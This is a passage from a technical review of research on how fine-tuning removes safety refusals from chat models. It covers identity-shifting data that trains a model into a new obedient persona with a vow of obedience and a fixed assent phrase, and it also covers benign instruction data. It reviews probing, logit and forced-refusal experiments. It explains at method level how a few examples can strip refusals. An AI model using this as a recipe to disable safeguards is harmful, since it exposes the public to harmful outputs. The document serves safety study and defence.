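- a declaration of total obedience
- a fixed opening phrase of assent
- a system prompt and a form of request that Qi and colleagues used again in the test

The repeated prompt matters because of how fine-tuning works. It adjusts the weights to minimize

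L = −Σ log p(a | s, u),

where a is the answer in a training example, s the system prompt and u the user's message. The model learns which answers to give after a particular prompt and message. When the test repeats the training prompt and addresses the model by its new name in the same form as before, it recreates the conditions under which the model learned to assent. The ten examples might have had much less effect in an ordinary conversation. Qi's team did not report a test without these cues.

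Without the fine-tuning, the original models had a harmfulness rate of 0% under the same instruction to be a new and obedient agent, and the instruction often triggered refusals. The training must therefore have contributed something beyond telling these models to take on the identity. But this control can't show whether the effect came from the new name, the vow or the opening phrase.

The opening phrase could plausibly explain the loss of refusals without any change in the model's character. A model that has learned to start every answer with assent has already passed the point where refusals usually occur, and the 2024 study found that Llama-2 often continues a harmful answer once it has started one. The vow could also work without a change of character, as a plain instruction that the model has learned to follow.

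To attribute the effect to the identity itself, researchers would have to vary these elements one at a time while keeping the number of examples and training passes the same.

| Experiment | What a loss of refusals would show |
|---|---|
| A new name, with the assistant's principles unchanged | A change of name is enough |
| A vow of obedience under the old name | Obedience matters without a new name |
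| The opening phrase alone, with neither name nor vow | A habit of assent is enough |
| All the original examples, with an ordinary prompt in the test | The change does not depend on cues from training |

If only the complete set of examples had a large effect, and the effect persisted under an ordinary prompt, a new identity would be a much better explanation. Changes in things the ten examples don't mention, such as the model's moral judgments or its willingness to contradict a user, would be further evidence of one.

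Xie's finding about order is another reason to doubt that identity explains everything, since the examples describe the same character in any order. But order can't explain the original Llama-2 result, because every weight update in those runs used all ten examples at once.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 with three methods that leave the model's original weights unchanged: LoRA; an adapter, which adds small trainable components to the network; and prefix tuning, which trains only extra internal vectors that come before the input. The table shows the harmfulness rates.

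| Training data | All weights | LoRA | Adapter | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-shifting | 72.1% | 67.3% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 16.1% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 24.8% |

Alpaca weakened refusals with every method, while the identity-shifting data did so only when training changed the model's main weights, either directly or through LoRA. This is a little surprising on the character account, because a trained prefix works much like a prompt, and prompts are the usual way to make a model play a character. But ten examples may be too few to train a useful prefix from scratch. Prefix tuning on 100 explicitly harmful examples did raise the rate to 42.4%. Qi's team did not report whether the model with the trained prefix used its new name. If it did and still refused, that would be good evidence that the name and the refusals are separate.

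### A partial test of identity

The closest thing to a controlled test of identity comes from *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used harmless data containing no promise to obey. GPT-4 had written the data, about 26,000 questions and answers about Singapore. In about 15% of the answers, GPT-4 mentions that it is an AI or a language model, usually to explain that it lacks recent information. Li's team rewrote the answers as plain paragraphs and made several versions of the dataset. In some they deleted the statements about being an AI, and in some they added an instruction to act as a tour guide. They then fine-tuned three chat models on each version and asked them 5,000 harmful questions. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

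| Version of the data | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| AI statements kept | 3.1 | 24.0 | 4.3 |
| AI statements kept, role added | 4.5 | 26.0 | 4.3 |
| AI statements deleted | 39.3 | 38.0 | 5.8 |
| AI statements deleted, role added | 64.2 | 32.8 | 6.4 |

The Llama-3 results match the character account's prediction. Reminders that the speaker is an AI preserved the refusals, and a human role did more damage once the reminders were gone. The role left the training error unchanged at 1.17, so the extra damage did not come from answers that were harder to learn and forced larger updates.

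However, in the deleted passages, GPT-4 typically followed its statements of identity with an apology or a remark that it could not provide something. Li and colleagues therefore removed thousands of small refusals along with the identity reminders, and a model that never sees a refusal in training may lose the habit of refusing, whatever its identity. Adding a role is a cleaner change, but it made Llama-3 less safe and Mistral slightly safer, and it hardly affected Qwen2. Any effect of identity in harmless data is therefore much stronger in some models than in others.

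### Adding refusals to the training data

Qi and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage by mixing in safety examples, which pair a harmful request with a refusal. When they added three of these to the ten identity-shifting examples, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate fell from 87.3% to 43.3%. Five brought it to 40.0% and ten to 13.0%. Safety examples helped less when the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, where the rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 of them and was still 22.1% with 1,000.

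These results don't show that Alpaca does deeper damage than the identity-shifting data, because the proportions of safety examples were so different. Ten safety examples made up half of the mixed identity-shifting data, while 1,000 made up only about 2% of the data in the Alpaca run. Perin and colleagues had more success with a similar proportion. In their more heavily trained Llama-2, a 2.5% share of safety examples reduced harmful compliance from 32% to 4% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and from 52% to 0% after fine-tuning on Dolly. With the identity-shifting data, a single safety example reduced it from 84.3% to 14%.

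One refusal would probably do little to change a character that obeys everything. The result is easier to understand if the model had mainly learned to begin its answers with assent, since even one counterexample shows that this opening is not always right. But a change of character could also explain the result. A refusal contradicts the vow of obedience, and a model that sees both may settle on being a helpful agent with a new name and the usual limits. Asking the protected models who they were would have helped to decide between these explanations, but neither team reports doing so.

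*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that too many safety examples made models reject harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Qi's team measured only answers to harmful requests in these experiments, so some of the drop in the harmfulness rate may have come from a general tendency to refuse.

### Does easy removal mean that safety is shallow?

Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training leads to "relatively surface-level changes to the model". They based this on the runs with explicitly harmful data, where ten examples and five weight updates gave Llama-2 a harmfulness rate of 50.0%. Meta had put far more data and effort into the safety training that these updates undid. The identity-shifting results seem to support this conclusion even more strongly, because their training examples contained nothing harmful.

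But Zheng and colleagues showed, using facts about invented people, that a model's behavior can be easy to disrupt even when the knowledge behind it survives. They argue that ten identity-shifting examples could hardly erase what more than 100,000 safety examples had taught, and that the model instead loses the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. On this view, fine-tuning may easily break the connection between recognizing harm and refusing, but leave the recognition intact.

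How easily fine-tuning removes safety behavior also depends on what replaces it. A chat model can already answer questions, including many harmful ones, because of its pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to make one familiar kind of response more likely than another. The character account predicts easy removal for the same reason. If a model can play many characters, a few examples may be enough to select a different one, however detailed the assistant's values are. Easy removal is therefore poor evidence for the mechanism account over the character account.

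The conclusion also lacks a comparison between safety and other behaviors learned in post-training. Showing that safety is unusually shallow would require trying to remove behaviors such as politeness or the habit of organizing answers into lists with equally few examples. If these disappeared just as quickly, the results would reflect fine-tuning in general more than anything particular to safety. GPT-3.5's lower score on MT-Bench suggests that ten examples could damage more than its refusals.

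Safety training also withstood some kinds of further training fairly well. After a full pass through Alpaca, 84% of Llama-2's answers to harmful requests still scored below 5. The 390 updates on Alpaca did less damage than five updates on the identity-shifting examples, which suggests that safety training doesn't make only a superficial change that any further training would undo.

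## What identity-shifting fine-tuning changes inside a model

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on either ten identity-shifting examples or ten explicitly harmful ones can make it answer most harmful requests. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of two such models to find out whether their safety behavior had failed in the same way.

Leong's team trained one copy on the identity-shifting examples from the 2023 experiments and another, called the harm-trained model here, on ten harmful requests with answers from a model that had no safety training. On the five-point scale from 2023, the average score for answers to harmful requests rose from nearly 1 to about 4.5 for both copies, and about 75% of the answers received the highest score. The team chose versions with similar scores so that internal differences would not simply reflect how harmful each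 model was.

The 2023 tests used the same system prompt as training, which told the model to obey, so the effect might have depended on that prompt. Leong and colleagues removed it and found that the identity-shifted model's harmfulness hardly changed. The model therefore complies with harmful requests even without the instruction, but this result doesn't show whether it has adopted a new character by default or learned a habit of agreeing. The researchers left the training prompts out of the rest of the study, so they measured the model's internals without an instruction to obey.

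The study divides a refusal into three stages. The model recognizes that the request is harmful and forms a signal to refuse, then opens its answer with words such as "Sorry, I cannot", and finally completes the refusal without adding anything harmful.

### Recognizing harm

To see how the aligned model recognizes harm, Leong's team wrote 55 pairs of requests that differed in as few words as possible, such as one about making a bomb and one about making a pie. They used activation patching to copy states from the run with the harmful request into the run with the harmless one, and measured how far this shifted the model's output from "Sure" toward "Sorry". The information that mattered was at the harmful words at first. It reached the start of the template text after the request by about layer 10 of 32, and the last token of the input by about layer 14.

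At each layer, the team then took the difference between the aligned model's mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at this last token and used it as a probe. They applied the same probes to both fine-tuned models. In the aligned model, the probes separated the two kinds of request well from layer 14 through the last layer. They performed similarly in the identity-shifted model. In the harm-trained model, they worked well in the middle layers but much worse after layer 19.

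All the accounts except forgetting predict that an identity-shifted model still recognizes harm. But the signal that survives in the identity-shifted model may be partly a signal to refuse. Leong's team call the probe's direction a harmfulness direction, yet they computed it in the same way, and at the same kind of token, as Arditi's team computed candidates for the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues also located the refusal signal at this token. The gating account predicts that the model forms a signal to refuse and then does not follow it. A mechanism that fails only after this signal has formed would also explain the result, but the character account doesn't explain why an obedient agent would keep preparing refusals.

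How much of the signal survived is less certain. One of the team's two measures was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher on the probe than a randomly chosen harmless one. If harmless requests score between 0 and 1 and harmful ones between 8 and 10, the AUC is 1. If the harmful scores then fall to between 2 and 3, the AUC is still 1, although most of the gap has gone. After benign fine-tuning that weakened refusals, Cao and colleagues found that a median of only 38% of the original separation remained at the template's last token, while the AUC never fell below 0.98. The other measure, the F1 score, is based on errors at a threshold, so it would fall if the harmful scores dropped a lot, but not necessarily if they dropped moderately.

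Leong's team did not include a benign fine-tune, which would have allowed a direct comparison. Identity-shifting data may leave the signal at this token at full strength, whereas benign data weaken it. This difference is a conjecture because the two studies used different models and measures.

### A shift that ignores harm

The identity shift barely affected the probe results. To see what the training did change, Leong and colleagues measured the average distance between each fine-tuned model's states and the aligned model's. The harm-trained model's states had moved much further for harmful requests than for harmless ones, while in the identity-shifted model the distance was about the same for both. They concluded that the identity shift is orthogonal to the harmfulness direction.

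If d is a direction of length 1 and fine-tuning adds a shift s to a state h, the new projection is

(h + s) · d = h · d + s · d.

If a shift s is orthogonal to the probe's direction d, then s · d = 0, and the probe's reading stays the same however large the shift is. For example, if the state is h = (5, 0, 2) and d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection of h onto d is 3. Adding s = (0, 0, 4) moves the state by 4 units, but the projection is still 3.

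However, the distances show only that identity-shifting moves the model's states by a similar amount whether or not a request is harmful. They do not prove that the shift is orthogonal to d. Subtracting 4d, for example, also moves a state by 4 units, but it lowers the projection from 3 to −1. If this happened to every request, harmful and harmless states would move equally far and the AUC would not change. The F1 scores are some evidence against a large common shift along d, because it would have caused errors at a fixed threshold.

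A change of character would look like this, since a character is present in every conversation, including harmless ones about pies. It could also be nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction, as Zhong and Li's compliant persona direction was. But learning a fixed opening phrase would look the same, because the model computes its first word from this state and the training examples taught it to begin every answer the same way.

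Later work has qualified the result for the harm-trained model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six aligned models on 100 harmful examples and applied frozen probes to 72 combinations of model, layer and training run. The AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.995, so the ranking of requests mostly survived. But accuracy at the original threshold was 60% or lower in 49 of the 72 cases, because the scores as a whole had shifted. A similar shift, rather than lost information, could explain some of the drop that Leong's team saw after layer 19. The drop also doesn't necessarily conflict with the intact harm signal that Zhao's team found after similar training, since they measured it at the end of the request. Neither result tests the more important half of the contrast, which is that the signal stays intact after identity-shifting.

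### Starting a refusal

Before a language model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The probability of a token v with logit z(v) is

p(v) = exp z(v) / Σ exp z(w),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For two tokens a and b, the sum cancels out and the odds are

p(a) / p(b) = exp[z(a) − z(b)].

Only differences between logits matter, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

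Leong and colleagues collected the most common first tokens of answers to harmful requests and measured how far fine-tuning had shifted their logits. The table shows some tokens whose logits shifted in both models.

| First token | Identity-shifted | Harm-trained |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | −6.6 | −14.9 |
| "Sorry" | −5.1 | −10.3 |
| "Unfortunately" | −2.7 | −7.2 |
| "Here" | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| "To" | +4.2 | +2.3 |

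The tokens that lost more than one unit, most of which typically open a refusal, fell by an average of 3.9 in the identity-shifted model and 7.0 in the harm-trained one. These averages cover eight tokens in the identity-shifted model and eleven in the harm-trained one. On the eight tokens common to both, the harm-trained model's average drop is 8.0, so the gap is slightly larger when the same tokens are compared. The tokens that gained rose by about the same amount in both models, 3.9 and 4.1.

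The largest gains reflect the training data. In the identity-shifted model, they went to "Ful" (+9.1) and "Of" (+8.6). "Of" begins the phrase of agreement the model learned, and "Ful" probably begins a form of "fulfill" from the same phrase. In the harm-trained model, the largest gain went to "1" (+12.9), which fits answers written as numbered steps.

For example, suppose the aligned model gives "Sorry" a logit of 20 and "Of" a logit of 10, so the odds favor "Sorry" by exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1. After identity-shifting, the logits are 14.9 and 18.6, and the odds favor "Of" by about 40 to 1. Either change alone would leave "Sorry" ahead, by about 134 to 1 if only "Sorry" fell and by about 4 to 1 if only "Of" rose. With these invented starting values, the higher logit for "Of", which begins the learned phrase, does more to displace the refusal than the lower logit for "Sorry".

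Measurements of individual modules support the same conclusion. Leong's team used the logit lens, which converts the output of a single attention or MLP module into logits, as though that module alone produced the next token. In both fine-tuned models, the MLP in the last layer contributed most to the change. It strongly promoted the new openings and had little effect on the old ones. Attention modules after layer 23 also promoted the new openings. The models differed in the earlier MLP modules. In the harm-trained model, those in layers 18 to 23, where the probes began to fail, promoted refusal words less than before. In the identity-shifted model, the MLP modules' effect on refusal words hardly changed.

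This is a problem for a simple version of the mechanism account, in which identity-shifting breaks the process that produces refusals. That description fits the harm-trained model better. In the identity-shifted model, much of the process seems to keep running, but later layers favor a different opening. The gating account also involves an intact refusal signal that is overridden late in the network, but it attributes the override to the active character. Here, a learned phrase could be enough to override the signal. The logit lens measures only a module's direct contribution to the next token, so it could miss an MLP module that affects refusals by changing what later layers do.

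Weng and colleagues found that the MLP modules matter at the same moment in six newer Qwen models, which can reason at length before they answer. A probe could detect harm throughout the reasoning, but the MLP modules pushed strongly toward refusal only when the answer began.

### Completing a refusal

If identity-shifting had changed only the opening words, supplying the old opening should repair the model. Leong's team tested this on harmful requests. They had the aligned model write five refusals for each request, cut these off at various lengths, and made the fine-tuned models continue from there. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged the results. The team then calculated

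normalized unsafe rate = unsafe answers with a refusal opening / unsafe answers without one.

A model that gave 80 unsafe answers on its own and 40 after a refusal opening would have a rate of 0.5.

The rate stayed at around 0.5 even with openings of up to 50 tokens, which is enough for an apology, a statement that the assistant cannot help, and most of a reason. The rate was generally higher for the identity-shifted model than for the harm-trained one. Adding Llama-2's standard safety prompt, which describes a respectful and honest assistant, helped only a little.

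The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, does better than this, with a normalized rate of at most about 0.24 across the five short refusal openings that Qi and colleagues tried. On Leong's evidence, identity-shifting therefore weakened even the tendency to continue a refusal once it has begun, which a model learns from ordinary text. A change confined to the first few words can't explain this weakening.

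The character account can explain why the model returns to the task after a refusal, since an agent that has sworn obedience would treat the refusal as a slip. Under the gating account, the new character would keep suppressing the refusal signal throughout the answer. The safety prompt's weak effect is slightly hard to explain under either account, because the prompt describes the old assistant and should help bring that character back.

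### A conflicting result

Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *No, of course I can!* and found nearly the opposite. They used different versions of a dataset of 5,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. One version put the obedient identity in the system prompt and the matching phrase before each answer. Another added only a cheerful phrase of agreement, with no new name or vow. They also trained a model on harmful data. The table shows percentages for 300 harmful requests.

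| Fine-tuning | Refusals | Harmful answers | Harmful answers after a forced refusal | Harmful answers after a forced non-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 8.7 | 3.7 | 87.0 |
| Identity-shifting | 17.3 | 73.0 | 5.0 | 87.3 |
| Phrase of agreement only | 13.0 | 56.0 | 3.0 | 86.3 |
| Explicitly harmful | 3.7 | 96.0 | 78.0 | 97.3 |

The identity-shifted model stopped refusing, but once an answer began with a refusal, it was almost as safe as the original. The harm-trained model carried on regardless. Kazdan's team describe this with the formula

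P(harm) = P(harm | refusal) × P(refusal) + P(harm | no refusal) × P(no refusal).

For the identity-shifted model, this gives 0.05 × 0.173 + 0.873 × 0.827, or about 0.73, which matches the measured rate. The conditional probabilities, 0.05 and 0.873, are close to the original model's, so nearly all the damage comes from the model refusing less often at the start. The formula is less accurate for the phrase of agreement, predicting about 75% harmful answers instead of 56%. Evidently, forced openings do not always have the same effect as openings the model generates itself.

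The phrase-only version, one of the controls missing from the 2023 experiments, reduced refusals at least as much as the phrase, name and vow together. In this model, a habit of agreeing is therefore enough to remove most refusals. The full identity produced more harmful answers, 73% against 56% for the phrase alone, so the name and vow may have added to the phrase's effect.

The two studies even disagree about which fine-tune does more damage to the later part of a refusal. The difference in training data could matter. Leong's team trained for five passes over ten examples, while Kazdan and colleagues trained for one pass over 5,000, and thousands of varied answers may preserve more of a model's ordinary behavior. The studies also used different models, forced openings and judges, which could affect the results. Chance may also play a part, because the effect of identity-shifting varies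 widely between runs. When Perin and colleagues repeated it three times on their more heavily trained Mistral model, the model complied with 68%, 0% and 42% of harmful requests.

Somewhat more evidence supports Kazdan's view. In Llama and Gemma models fine-tuned on the harmless datasets, forced refusals reduced harmful answers to between 3% and 14%. Letting the aligned model write the first 15 tokens worked nearly as well. Qi's team found that constraining the first five tokens protected both Llama-2 and Gemma 7B. In Gemma, the rate of harmful answers after identity-shifting was 9.1% instead of 83.6%. Leong's result comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so it shows that identity-shifting can affect more than the opening words, but not that it usually does.

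### The missing measure of character

Leong's team did not measure the model's character, such as whether the identity-shifted model had new opinions or made different moral judgments. Asking the model its name would not have measured this, because a model can speak as someone else while its own representation of what is true stays nearly the same. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to play a persona adopted the new identity in 98.4% of tests. Yet in Llama 3.3 70B, false claims that the character would have believed moved only 0.05 toward the internal region for true statements, compared with a corresponding movement of 0.28 in models that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned.

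A more direct test would use the shift that Leong's team found. Researchers could compute its cosine similarity with a persona direction for obedience, obtained from conversations that do not contain the trained phrase, and do the same for a model trained on the phrase alone. If the shift pointed toward obedience only in the model with the new identity, that would be internal evidence for the character account, which has none so far.

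## Which harmless data weaken refusals, and whether models still recognize harm

In November 2026, Cao and colleagues tested benign data, which Leong and colleagues had not done, in a much larger study of 138 fine-tuned models. They measured which harmless datasets weaken refusals and whether the models that refuse less can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Instruction-style and task-style data

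The study used five datasets and eight open chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion weights. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network for each token. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming requests) were the instruction-style datasets, and GSM8K and MedQA (medical exam questions) were the task-style ones. Cao's team fine-tuned every model on every dataset three times with LoRA, using a different random seed each time. They also trained all the weights of two models on the instruction-style data.

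They then gave each model 288 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and had two other language models label the answers. After LoRA, the two labels agreed on whether an answer complied 98.7% of the time. After full fine-tuning, which made the answers less fluent, they agreed 93.3% of the time. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models fulfilled, with the range across datasets and seeds.

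| Model | Before fine-tuning | After instruction-style data | After task-style data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 | 0.3–1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 | 21.9–28.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 9.7–23.6 | 1.7–5.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 6.9–47.6 | 0.3–35.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 10.1–35.8 | 0.7–1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 |
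| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 11.1–21.9 | 0.3–2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 0.7 | 53.5–84.4 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights | 3.1 | 40.6–70.8 | not tested |

Cao and colleagues count a run as weakening refusals if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven models other than the mixture-of-experts model, Dolly in 18 of them and Code-Alpaca in 15. The median rise was 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. MedQA never weakened refusals, and GSM8K did so only in OLMo-2-13B, where harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points with every seed.

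Some results varied widely with the random seed. After fine-tuning on Code-Alpaca, Qwen3-14B fulfilled 10.1%, 13.2% or 35.8% of the harmful requests, depending only on the seed. The three seeds usually gave closer results, with a median gap of 5 percentage points between the highest and the lowest. A moderate difference between two datasets is therefore weak evidence if it comes from one run of each.

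Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) drew the distinction between the two styles of data in *Do as I do (Safely)*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on each of seven task-style datasets, including GSM8K, true-or-false questions and sentences to complete. After training on any of these datasets in its usual format, the model still fulfilled none of the harmful instructions in the test. On a second set of harmful questions, it gave harmful answers less often than the original model, which did so 19% of the time. GPT-3.5, trained on one of these datasets, gave harmful answers 0.19% of the time.

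Eiras and colleagues contrast their 0% with the 16.1% that Qi's team measured after fine-tuning on Alpaca in 2023. This exaggerates the difference, because Eiras's team took its harmful instructions from AdvBench, on which Qi's team measured only 5.2%. The comparison by Cao's team is better evidence because they used the same models, requests and training settings for both styles.

Task-style data are not always safe, however. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024), fine-tuning on 100 random GSM8K problems made Llama-2-7B-Chat give harmful answers to 41.0% of requests. Eiras's team had trained the same model on all 7,473 problems without this effect. The most obvious difference is that He's team went through their examples five times, while Eiras's team went through the whole dataset once. The results from He's team also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation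 of 17.5 points.

Both the mechanism and the character accounts can explain why the style of the data matters. On the mechanism account, training a model to choose among four options should do little to change how it begins answers to open requests, whereas Alpaca trains those beginnings directly. On the character account, exam answers give little evidence of how far an assistant would go to please a user. The damage from Code-Alpaca is a little harder to explain by a change of character, because most of its answers are code.

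### Measuring how well a model separates harm from harmlessness

Cao and colleagues used frozen probes to find out what had changed inside the models. They probed the last token of the request, where earlier work had found a signal of harm, and the last token of the chat template, where it had found a signal of refusal. They fitted the probes on each aligned model with 864 requests, half of them harmful, and tested them on 576 others.

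A probe gives each request a score, and the separation between harmful and harmless requests is

d′ = (m_harmful − m_harmless) / s,

where the two m's are the mean scores and s is the pooled standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within each group. The retention is the separation in the fine-tuned model divided by the separation in the aligned model. A value of 1 means that the original probe works as well as before.

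Suppose harmful requests average 10 in the aligned model, harmless ones average 0, and the spread is 1, so d′ is 10. If fine-tuning shrinks the gap between the averages to 0.53 of its original size and multiplies the spread by 1.30, d′ falls to 5.3 / 1.3, or about 4.1, and the retention is 0.41. These two factors are the medians that Cao's team measured at the template's last token in models with weakened refusals. The median retention in these models was 0.38, slightly different because the median gap and the median spread may come from different models.

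At the last token of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models and was unrelated to how much harmful compliance had risen. It was 1.03 even in the version of Ministral-8B that fulfilled 91.7% of harmful requests. In models with weakened refusals, training moved the state at this token by a median of 54% of the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless state, but in ways that hardly affected the probe.

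The results were very different at the template's last token, where median retention was 0.38 in models with weakened refusals and 0.87 in the others. For each of the eight original models, every fine-tuned version with weakened refusals retained less than every fine-tuned version without them. Only harmful requests moved, shifting toward the harmless side. At the original threshold, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request, and it never mistook a harmless request for a harmful one.

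The request for instructions on robbing a bank is a typical case. Before fine-tuning, it scored 1.02 at the template's last token in Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the score fell to 0.52, and the model answered with a plan. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the score was 1.01, and the model refused.

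Other requests show that the position doesn't fully determine whether the model refuses. In the same Alpaca version, a request for tools that collect email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied. A request about stealing personal information stayed almost unchanged, at 0.99, and the model refused. But a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, and the model still declined, explaining that this was not recommended instead of giving its stock refusal.

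### Which harmful requests get through

Within a single model, the requests it fulfilled had usually moved furthest. Across the models with weakened refusals, the harmful requests they fulfilled had a median of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those they refused. Earlier, at the end of the request, the fulfilled ones were still at 0.95, so these models represented a request as harmful shortly before they agreed to it.

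Cao and colleagues found little sign in their probe scores that the requests the aligned model was least sure about were the first to get through after fine-tuning. Scores from the aligned model poorly predicted which requests the fine-tuned model would fulfill, with a median AUC of 0.45 to 0.68 depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance. Scores from the fine-tuned model predicted this better, at 0.70 to 0.96. However, the probe measures only one kind of borderline case, so some refusals may have been weak in ways it could not detect.

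The signal also weakened before most of the behavior changed. Cao's team examined one LoRA run for each model and dataset at several points during training. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, median retention at the template's last token had fallen to 0.50 after only 25 of the 200 steps. By then, harmful compliance had risen by 9 points, compared with 22 by the end. This fits Qi's 2024 finding that the first few updates cause most of the damage. This timing is expected if the weaker signal caused the lost refusals, but a common cause that affected the signal first could also explain it.

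### How reliable the probes are

Harmful and harmless requests can differ in length, style or source, and a probe might detect one of these differences instead of harm. Fine-tuning might also move information about harm to a direction that a frozen probe misses. Cao's team therefore repeated the measurements with other probes and other requests. The table shows median retention in models with weakened refusals before the slash and in the other models after it.

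| Measurement | Last token of the request | Last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Original frozen probe | 1.03 / 1.01 | 0.38 / 0.87 |
| New probe fitted on each fine-tuned model | 1.03 / 1.02 | 0.67 / 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 / 1.01 | 0.51 / 0.90 |
| Pairs of requests with equal word counts | 1.02 / 1.01 | 0.41 / 0.87 |
| Similar-looking safe and unsafe requests | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.96 |
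| Requests from other sources | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.46 / 0.89 |
| Probe for the length of a request | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.72 |

New probes recovered about half of the loss at the template's last token. The signal had therefore partly just changed form and partly weakened in any form a linear probe can find.

The probe for length is a useful comparison because length has nothing to do with harm. It also became less accurate at the template's last token, even in models that kept their refusals. Fine-tuning evidently disturbs this token in general, unsurprisingly, since every training example affects the first word of the answer. The harm probe stands out because its accuracy fell much more in models with weakened refusals and only slightly in the others.

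The probes performed worst on requests they had not been built for. Cao's team took harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca, so the probes could partly rely on differences between these collections. With other sources, the AUC was only 0.83 to 0.96 in the aligned models, and 0.67 to 0.93 when the harmless requests were written to look harmful. In fine-tuned models with weakened refusals, 84% of the separation remained at the end of the request.

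The general claim that models still recognize harm is therefore slightly too strong. On unfamiliar requests, benign fine-tuning seems to blur the distinction between harmful and harmless a little. But the AUC fell by at most 0.07, far too little for forgetting to explain why some models went from refusing nearly everything to fulfilling half of the harmful requests. The drop at the template's last token was also much larger on the same requests.

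In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Llama-3-8B using a different method. They computed a compliance direction by subtracting the model's average internal state during refusals from its average state during compliant answers to the same harmful requests. Because the requests are identical, the direction can't simply represent how harmful they are, although it might represent the harmful content of the compliant answers. After benign fine-tuning, the model's states for harmful requests had moved much further along this direction than along a separate direction for harm. Its states for harmful and harmless requests also remained clearly separated.

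Cao's team also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons before it answers. The signal at the end of the request again persisted, with retention of 1.01 to 1.04, but retention at the template's last token fell to between 0.60 and 0.70 after fine-tuning on the instruction-style data. They could not compare refusals before and after fine-tuning because the model almost stopped reasoning once it was trained on these data. It is therefore still unclear whether the main result applies to current reasoning models.

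### What the weaker signal explains

Cao and colleagues measured the two signals but did not intervene on either, and they do not claim that the weaker signal causes the loss of refusals.

The results at the template's last token call for caution for another reason. In aligned models, the probe there flagged nearly all harmful requests from other sources, but also 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful, which such models often refuse. At the end of the request, the probe flagged only 1% to 6% of these harmless requests. The signal at the template's last token thus seems to track the model's inclination to refuse more than the harm in the request. If so, the signal would almost inevitably weaken as refusals do, and the close relation between them explains less than it seems to.

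The strength of the signal also relates to refusal differently in different models. In Qwen3-32B, versions with weakened refusals retained 0.57 to 0.76. Some versions of Gemma-3-12B retained only 0.42 to 0.50, although their harmful compliance had risen by no more than 8 points. Whether a model refuses must therefore depend partly on something other than the remaining separation. One possibility is that some aligned models start with a stronger tendency to refuse than necessary.

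Even so, the results narrow down the explanations. If a model still represents harm at the end of the request but is less inclined to refuse by the end of the template, the problem is probably in the connection between recognizing harm and refusing, as the mechanism account suggests. The gating account, in which a character blocks the signal late in the network, fits less well, at least for benign data, because in five of the eight models the signal was already weaker halfway through the layers. Some of the signal does survive, though, so a character might still block what remains.

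A more compliant character would produce the same two probe results as a broken connection. Measuring traits unrelated to refusals could distinguish the two explanations, but Cao's team did not do this.

### Do a few examples cause most of the damage?

The examples in Alpaca need not all be equally damaging. Each example changes the model's weights according to its gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each weight, how quickly the error on that example would rise if the weight increased. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. A small step on a harmless example z therefore also changes the error on a harmful answer z′, which falls by approximately

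η g(z) · g(z′),

where g is the gradient and η the step size. If g(z) is (2, 1) and g(z′) is (1, −1), the product is 2 − 1 = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the harmful answer's error falls by about 0.1, so this answer becomes more likely although z has nothing to do with it. If g(z′) were (−1, −1), the product would be −3, and the same step would make the harmful answer less likely.

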